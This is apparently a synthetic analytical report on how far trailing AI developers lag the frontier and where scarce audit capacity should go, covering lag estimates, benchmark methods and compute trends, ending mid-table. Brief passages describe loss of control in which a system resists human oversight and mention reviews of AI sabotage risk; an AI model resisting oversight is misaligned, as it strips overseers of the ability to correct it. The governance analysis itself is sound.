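# Will trailing AI developers pose significant risk within a year, and where should limited audit capacity go?

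## Who are the trailing AI developers, and what does an audit examine?

An AI audit is an independent check on whether a company that builds artificial intelligence manages the dangers of its models as well as it claims to. Audits need specialists, who are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the groups doing outside safety assessments of advanced AI employ only a few hundred people in total. They cannot examine every developer in depth, so regulators, insurers or the auditors themselves have to decide which companies to examine and how closely.

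Most proposals for audits start with the few companies whose models are the most capable in the world. Trailing developers are a larger and more varied group of companies that train their own general-purpose models and reach the same abilities some months later. They complicate the choice of whom to audit. Their models are weaker than the best at any given time but keep improving, and an audit of a leader reveals little about how a trailing developer in another country tests or guards its own models.

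### Weights, compute and benchmarks

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the company's website or programming interface. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can "download, run, and modify" it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A company can filter requests to a closed model, ban an abusive customer or withdraw the model altogether, but it has none of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded.

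Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce a model. It appeals to regulators because it is easy to quantify, but it is an imperfect guide to ability. Early rules focused mainly on pre-training, the first and longest phase. Brundage and colleagues point out that two other uses of computing power have since become more important: reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards, and the extra calculation a finished model can do on a hard problem.

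Benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of tasks, measure ability more directly, but each gives only a partial picture. In figures that Amazon (2026) published with its new Ergo model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, but lost to it by 35.7 to 61.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, which sets scientific tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field, which matters if that field is hacking or biology. It also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the real gap is wider than the scores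 show.

### The field in December 2026

A leading developer is one whose best model is at the frontier, the highest level of ability that any model has reached, or within about three months of it. Three American companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368, on a long-run index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Membership of this group is not fully settled. In October the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, wrote that people had thought Google was out of the race until its Gemini 4 Argon brought it back that month.

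The table below compares the main developers' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line. The Grok score comes from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). The others come from Amazon, which ran some of the tests itself and took the remaining scores from a public leaderboard.

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
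| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 65.2 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 58.3 |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | – |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 63.3 |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | Open | 46.2 |
| SpaceXAI | US | Grok 4.7 | Closed | 38.0 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Open | 36.9 |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | Open | 30.1 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | Open | 12.9 |
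| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | – |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | Open | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro | Open | – |

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company and formerly xAI, is close to the line between leading and trailing developers. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reported a score of 61 for that model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Anthropic's Fable 5. Musk predicted that the next version would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), but Grok 4.7, which came out in September, did not. By the company's own figures, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and electrical engineering but trailed it by 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. All three leaders also released new models that autumn. Grok 4.7 is still competitive on some tasks. It scored 44% on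 a test of following long company policies in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboards, above Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6% and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scores about the same as Grok 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Grok 4.6*. Meta has kept that model's weights private, but it publishes the weights of weaker models, including Muse Glimmer, which Axios describes as small enough to run on a laptop.

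Mistral released the weights of Large 4, its flagship, in late October. The company called it the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*) and pitched it to businesses that feared losing access to closed AI. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which outscored Large 4 on all seven coding tests in Amazon's comparison.

Most of the other strong open-weight developers are Chinese, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is nearest to the frontier. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's current index, below only Opus 5.5 at 58 and above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November,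 the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score 64 days earlier. The count grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days, just past the three-month line.

The rest of the Chinese group is further back. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in October, six to seven months behind the closed ones. AISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the older GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Alibaba has published the weights of many but not all of its Qwen models. According to 佘, Chinese developers released only fast, cheap models and no flagships from late July until K3.1 Pro came out, so the group's apparent closeness to the frontier this autumn is due in large part to one company.

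"Trailing" and "open-weight" describe different things, though many developers are both. Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 trail the leading models but have closed weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights and was barely behind the leading models for a few weeks.

### What counts as significant risk

Every developer's models make mistakes, but most of these mistakes do little harm. The prospect of severe harm would justify assigning scarce auditors to a company. That harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to break into important computer systems or develop a biological weapon. It could also come from loss of control, which Brundage and colleagues divide into a passive form, where people can no longer monitor or correct what a system does, and an active form, where the system resists their oversight.

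Their own list of subjects for auditors is longer, and includes risks such as emotional dependence on chatbots and the theft of models and user data. Theft is especially relevant to trailing developers, because anyone who steals a leader's weights gets its model without the lag.

### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026 with 48 authors. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. The others include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and several universities. Not all of the authors endorse every claim. Some of their employers already assess AI companies or could expect to, and this interest is a reason for some caution about their case for more auditing. Their account of what audits cannot detect is easier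 to trust because it runs against that interest.

In an audit, as they define it, an independent party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" confirms a developer's claims about safety and security and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Outside testers lack that access, so they use a released model much as a customer would and see what it can do. This can be enough to establish that a model has a dangerous ability, and for an open-weight model it requires no help from the developer. But testers cannot establish this way whether the company ran the safety tests it describes, whether staff are using a stronger unreleased model internally, or who has the authority to overrule the safety team before a launch.

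Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and governance, including release decisions, security procedures, incident response and staff habits. They insist on auditing the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the rest. For example, a flagship product may have excellent safeguards while a preview version for business partners has few. A company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the auditors leave. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it as part of an agent, a program that chains many actions together. And even if the public interface is well defended, a thief who can copy the weights from a poorly defended server can run the model with no safeguards.

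### The four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how far they rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues grade them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors query several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off, read its reasoning traces, and receive written statements and a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, such as writing working exploit code, and they will notice a safeguard that fails in basic ways. They will miss abilities that take more skill to draw out, differences between the paperwork and what staff do, and anything the company deliberately hides. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models has been described as one of the first audits at this level.

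At AAL-2, the auditors stay for months. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff across departments, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. This exposes negligence or cherry-picked test results, at least in the areas the auditors sample. They would probably miss a secret training run or a sustained effort at concealment, because at this level they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

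AAL-3 relaxes most of that assumption. Auditors would work with a company for years, see inside all its models, have authority to look anywhere, and track its computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. They could still be deceived if their monitoring equipment were corrupted or several parties colluded. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. It calls for tamper-evident records, physical checks on chips, unannounced inspections and separate audit teams, so that the findings hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat. A wholly new method of evasion, or chips compromised before delivery, could defeat even these measures. In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and their most optimistic estimates were early 2027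 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It defines "frontier" broadly, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best across a wide range of benchmarks. The definition is based on ability rather than compute or spending because ability bears more directly on risk, though the proposal acknowledges that any single time limit has problems. In December 2026 this definition covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 93 days behind, and Ergo, which is 177 days behind. As an illustration of "most advanced", the proposal suggests companies that have, within the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time. Moonshot would qualify. But the proposal is mainly about closed-weight models and says that only part of it applies to open ones,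 so it fits Moonshot, the follower nearest the frontier, rather badly.

One reason they give for auditing the leaders first is that people understand the newest abilities least, and lessons from those audits can help with weaker models that reach the same point later. Their reason for auditing other developers too is that partial coverage burdens careful companies and leaves the public exposed to careless ones. How to weigh these reasons depends partly on the length of the lag. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average for open-weight models since January 2026, which leaves little time to prepare for a follower's next release. It also depends on whether a model becomes less risky as it falls behind. A model that can help someone make a pathogen keeps that ability when a better model appears, though how well others can defend against it may change in the meantime.

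## How far behind are the trailing developers?

The best trailing models are probably four to eight months behind the leaders in general capability. Individual estimates range from about two to ten months, and testers have disagreed by a factor of two about the same model. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests they choose and how sure they need to be before calling two models equal. Nearly all the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they describe Moonshot and Z.ai better than SpaceXAI or Meta.

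### Lag and score gap

The lag is the time between a leading model and a trailing model reaching the same level of capability. The score gap is the difference in test scores between the best leading model and the best trailing model on the same day. On a graph of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two groups and the score gap is the vertical distance.

If the leaders improve steadily, a follower's lag in years is its gap in points divided by the leaders' yearly gain. For example, if the leaders gain 12 points a year, a follower 6 points behind has a lag of six months. If the leaders speed up to 24 points a year and the follower still reaches each level six months after they do, the gap doubles to 12 points but the lag stays the same.

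Something similar happened to Kimi K3.1 Pro this autumn. At its launch in October, it was three points below the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap widened because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time, which could explain part of the increase. While the gap in points roughly quadrupled, Kimi's lag on Raschka's count, which uses a related index, grew by less than half, from 64 days to 93.

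The lag is usually the more useful of the two for auditors, because it is roughly how long they have to prepare after a worrying ability first appears at a leading company.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day comparison

Epoch AI builds the ECI by fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its ECI. Where the curve is steep, a small rise in general ability turns a poor score into a nearly perfect one. Raw percentages therefore exaggerate some differences between models and hide others, and a combined scale reduces this problem.

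Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 appear inconsistent. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. In a separate analysis, it found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or nearly seven months rather than four.

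Most of the missing three months come from how Epoch AI decides that a follower has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. It counted the days since that date, then averaged the counts. To test for significance, it used bootstrapping, which meant randomly resampling its benchmark data many times and recalculating every model's score each time. It counted the open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns.

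This rule is generous because an open model can score lower than a closed one and still count as its equal. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the end of May, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so under the stricter rule Kimi was 191 days behind on 28 May, a little over six months. The remaining difference between six months and seven is within the margin of error, because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to more than nine months at 14 points a year.

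Models with fewer benchmark results also pass the 5% rule more easily, because their ranges of plausible scores are wider. Four months is best read as the shortest lag that the data do not rule out, and six months as the central estimate.

ECI scores also change after they are published. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 in the May data to 161.7 by September. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Subtracting a follower's score in one month's table from a leader's in another can easily give an error of two points, or nearly two months of progress.

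### CAISI's item-response method

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and combines them with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. When students answer questions of varying difficulty, the theory estimates from the pattern of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

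p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, which for the general scale cover 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On its charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with that lead solves a task 91% of the time if the weaker model solves it 50% of the time, and 53% of the time if the weaker model solves it 10% of the time.

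CAISI measures a model's lag by finding an older American model with similar ability and comparing their release dates. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the older model was GPT-5.2. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the lag was six months. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind.

The method does not require all models to take the same tests, so it can compare new models with much older ones. CAISI also controlled the conditions unusually well. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, after checking that its copy reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published. For mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It tested the American models with their outer safety filters off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The comparison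 therefore shows what the models can do at their best, which is the right basis for judging danger.

The formula's main weakness is that it represents ability with a single number. It assumes that a model that is better than another at one task is better at all of them, but real models have uneven skills. If a developer has trained its model heavily on the kind of problem in a public benchmark, the good results there also raise the estimate of the model's general ability.

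### Counting threshold crossings

A third method measures the lag on one benchmark at a time instead of using a combined scale. It divides the scores into steps, usually of five percentage points. Each measurement of the lag is the time between a closed model first passing a step, say 40%, and an open-weight model first passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps on various benchmarks on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same steps on 20 January 2025, which gives several measurements of about 4.3 months.

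The method produced about 110 usable measurements when applied to 17 benchmarks in spring 2026. The lag was about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose owners keep the questions mostly secret.

No benchmark has results for every model, so someone has to judge whether the first model recorded as passing a step was the first to do so. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and people overruled it where they thought it had rejected good data. The method is also biased towards long lags. Scores vary by chance, so the first model to pass a step has often been lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early by luck.

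### GLM-5.2 on five scales

How far GLM-5.2 trails depends on the measure used. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it three weeks to two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the Artificial Analysis index, matches it with GPT-5.4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) found that it had overtaken GPT-5.2 on the paper's own set of agent tests, which included command-line work and web research. It scored 152.0 on the ECI, a level that Gemini 3 Pro was the first to exceed.

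| Yardstick | Closed model that marks the level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding only | Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, item response | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| ECI, higher score required | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The developer's own figure is the outlier. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding when it came out, but CAISI's own software test found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was four months old by then. The figures in the bottom three rows are close to one another, even though they come from different tests by different groups.

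### Why the estimates disagree

Trailing models lag further behind on private tests, most likely because their developers tune them to public benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects. A developer can do this without copying any questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. CAISI's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points (75% to 81%) on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, but by 36 points (42% to 78%) on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language. Part of the difference could arise because PortBench is harder, which leaves strong models more room to pull ahead. But DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern, with 74% on the public test and 44% on the private one.

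Faulty hosting could make the private lags look longer than they are. Owners of private tests do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they often run the open model through another company that promises not to keep the data. At some of these companies, software errors or poor configuration lower the model's scores. This cannot explain the PortBench result, since CAISI hosted the models itself. Leading developers' access to test questions may also lengthen the private lags. OpenAI, for example, has had access to part of the mathematics test FrontierMath, and any benefit its models gained would make them pass each step earlier.

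New tests of realistic work, which developers have had little time to train for, also tend to show a wide gap. Surge AI has a set of 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgement, such as choosing a design or noticing a hidden risk in an unfamiliar system. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.2%, although Raschka's index rates the two as equals. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 50.6%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so a low score on this test does not by itself show that a company is trailing. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, but they kept using Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model was better and partly because they did not trust benchmarks to reflect real work.

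Indexes also weight subjects differently, so a trailing developer's model can pass a leader's on one index while the leader's ranks first on another. GPT-6 Astra set a mathematics record of 170 on Epoch's scale, but Lee found it behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Astra shared first place on the ECI that same week. The lag in a single field, such as cyber, can also differ from the overall lag.

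All of these methods measure the lag from the leader's release of a model, but leaders often have a model for months before releasing it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable 5, a related model released in June. Adding 114 days to a six-month lag would make it almost ten months. However, followers also hold models back, though probably for less time, so only the difference between the two delays should be added. The release date is the better starting point for measuring when the public first had access to an ability, while the end of training is closer to when the ability first existed anywhere.

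The lag also depends on the choice of finishing date. Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September. The lag is 52 days if it ends when Moonshot offered Kimi through its own service, and 64 days if it ends when Moonshot published the weights. Raschka and the threshold method measure the lag on the day of a release, when it is shortest. Epoch averages it over every day, including the weeks before a better open model replaces the current best, and this alone makes its figure longer.

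### Looking backward and looking forward

Every lag given so far is the time since the leading developers were at the trailing developers' current level. For planning audits, it would be more useful to know how long the trailing developers will take to reach the leaders' current level, but nobody can measure that until they reach it. The two times are equal only if the lag stays constant.

Figures from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) illustrate the difference. They use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the closed models needed 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months to gain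 that lead, which is the backward lag Mozilla reports. At their own faster pace, the open models would need 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months to reach the level of today's closed models.

If both trends continued, the open models would overtake the closed ones in about 11 months. That extrapolation is doubtful, since followers have reached many capability levels quickly because a leader had already shown how, and they would lose that help if they took the lead.

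### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Estimates of the lag vary by method. Epoch AI found that trailing developers were an average of three months and about 7 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from January 2023 to October 2025. In early 2026 they were four months and 8 points behind. The increase is slight, and the range around the later gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier value. By 1 September 2026 the gap had shrunk to 5 points, because Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July and the frontier had barely moved since GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

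CAISI's figure for the lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence that trailing developers are catching up, because the two models scored within about two points of each other on all four software and science tests in CAISI's comparison, which is inside the margin of error.

The threshold method showed the lag growing on both public and private tests after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and followers were at their closest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, and starting from one rather than the other may well reverse the trend, so neither trend should carry much weight.

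Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that followers catch up twice as fast in each era of AI. They define three eras, in which developers concentrated first on scale, then on reasoning and then on agents, and time how long open models took to match the first important closed model in each. By their count this took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, when an updated R1 matched the first of OpenAI's o1 models in May 2025, and 4.8 months in the agent era, when Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5. The reasoning era's figure depends on which version of R1 counts as the match. Raschka and the threshold method both place the original R1 at that level in January 2025, after 4.3 months, which would mean that the lag grew slightly between the last two eras instead of halving. The agent era's figure also depends on which closed model is the starting point, since starting from GPT-5.2 instead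 of Opus 4.5 gives six months.

The same paper's description of a cycle is more convincing. A leader finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it was done and close in. Raschka's figures for large releases are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. They show no clear trend, although Moonshot did get closer between its two Kimi releases.

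Fitting a trend line to each side and comparing the lines would smooth out these swings. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends this method because it treats both sides alike and shows how fast the gap is changing. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on the type of line used, and that a line hides real, abrupt changes. If Kimi K3 was the start of a faster trend, this method would be slow to show it.

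### The lag for individual developers

Among these companies, those with closed weights are no closer to the frontier than those with open weights, so open weights don't explain why they trail. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. Each lag is the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the trailing model to the release of the trailing model.

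| Model | Developer | ECI | Points behind Fable 5 | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 156.4 | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | 156.2 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 155.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 155.2 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 | 10 | 7 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 150.2 | 12 | 9 |
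| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 142.5 | 20 | 16 |

These lags are rough estimates. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the other models' scores held fixed, the bottom of that range would put it seven months behind and the top less than three. The order of neighbouring models therefore means little, but the gap between Moonshot and Mistral is too large to be noise. Artificial Analysis had Grok 4.6 within one point of Fable 5 that same month, but on Epoch's broader collection of tests it was half a year behind.

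The table predates Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Of these, only Kimi gives some reason to think the lag is much shorter, mainly because of its scores on Artificial Analysis's indexes. On 3 December it scored 337 points on the index that Raschka used, against 368 for Fable 5.2 and 323 for Ergo.

A lag of four to eight months is a defensible estimate for the best trailing model at a typical moment. The lower end comes from Epoch's generous rule, Mozilla's estimate and the better results on public tests. The upper end comes from CAISI's figure for DeepSeek and the shorter of the private-test lags. Six months is a reasonable single estimate, since Epoch's stricter rule, CAISI's more recent assessment and the tests of agents all give that figure. On the day of a strong release, the lag can briefly drop to two or three months, at least on public tests. On private tests or unfamiliar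 work, it could be as long as ten months.

Most of the other large followers were a further month or two behind in the summer, and Mistral was more than a year behind. Even the leaders' scores overstate what their models can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

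## How do capability gains spread from the leaders to the rest?

Capability gains reach trailing developers mainly because training a model to a given level takes several times less compute each year, while the followers' own compute grows. On current estimates, these two trends alone would leave a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute about nine months behind. The best followers are about six months behind, so they may be getting help from elsewhere, most likely from distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Published research, staff moves and other companies' open weights also help, and stealing a leader's weights would remove the lag.

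### Cheaper training

A developer can reach the same ability with less computation if it has a better model design, training method or data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall and better algorithms for the rest.

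The important rate for followers is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates this rate from models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median and almost 60 in a weighted average.

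Those figures are shaky because the results for individual levels ran from 2 to about 30,000, and each came from only two to eight models. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high numbers. When Scher left both out, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. It is harder to answer the objections that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and that reasoning models need less training partly because they do more computation each time someone uses them. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

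Other estimates are mostly lower. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues gives a well-known figure of 3, but its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), compared models directly and found a median of about 10, though it calls this method "quite unreliable". Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6 when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews most of this work, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

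A tenfold gain in efficiency each year seems too high to come from better algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek's V3, which appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, would have to be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including text written by stronger models, so the measured rate probably already includes some distillation.

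Small companies may also gain less than large ones from the same idea. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold improvement that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In small training runs, the innovations they tested, together with others from the literature, accounted for less than a factor of 100. Much of the rest appeared only at larger scale. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 in a run of 3 × 10^16. Their largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated to 10^23, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. If the pattern holds, though, some of the progress that other studies credit to new ideas came from bigger training runs.

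### More computing power

Followers can also use more chips to reach a level of ability the leaders reached earlier. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leaders are expanding faster, with Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Chinese developers start with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). They also have less revenue to close the gap with. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. American export controls restrict their access to the best Nvidia chips, and Huawei, the main domestic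 alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year.

Chinese companies can get around these limits by renting chips through foreign cloud services, and some smuggle them. Most of the world's compute is outside the top labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so there is plenty to rent. Estimates of a Chinese developer's disadvantage based on its reported spending could therefore be too high.

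Meta and SpaceXAI are exceptions, because a shortage of chips is not the main thing holding them back. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* lists both among the five AI labs with the most compute in late 2025. Their best models were still about six months behind the leaders' this summer, roughly level with DeepSeek's.

### A simple model of the lag

The effects of cheaper training and growing compute combine in a short formula. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of ability by a factor *a* each year, that every developer's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and that the leader has *k* times as much compute as the follower. When the leader reaches a new level, the follower falls short by a factor of *k*. Each year it makes up a factor of *a* × *g*, because it has *g* times as much compute and needs only 1/*a* as much. It reaches the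 leader's old level after *t* years, when (*a* × *g*)^*t* = *k*. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(k) / ln(a × g)

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute (*k* = 10), algorithms improve threefold a year (*a* = 3) and compute grows 2.5-fold (*g* = 2.5). The lag is then ln(10) / ln(7.5) = 2.30 / 2.01 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months.

The formula also gives a follower's effective disadvantage from its actual lag. If the lag is six months, the disadvantage is 7.5^0.5, or about 2.7. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be performing as if it had more than a third, so something other than compute would have to account for the remaining factor of 3.7.

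How much is left to explain depends heavily on *a*, as the next table shows. The table keeps *g* at 2.5, the latest worldwide figure.

| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Basis | Lag with a tenth of the compute (months) | Disadvantage implied by a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
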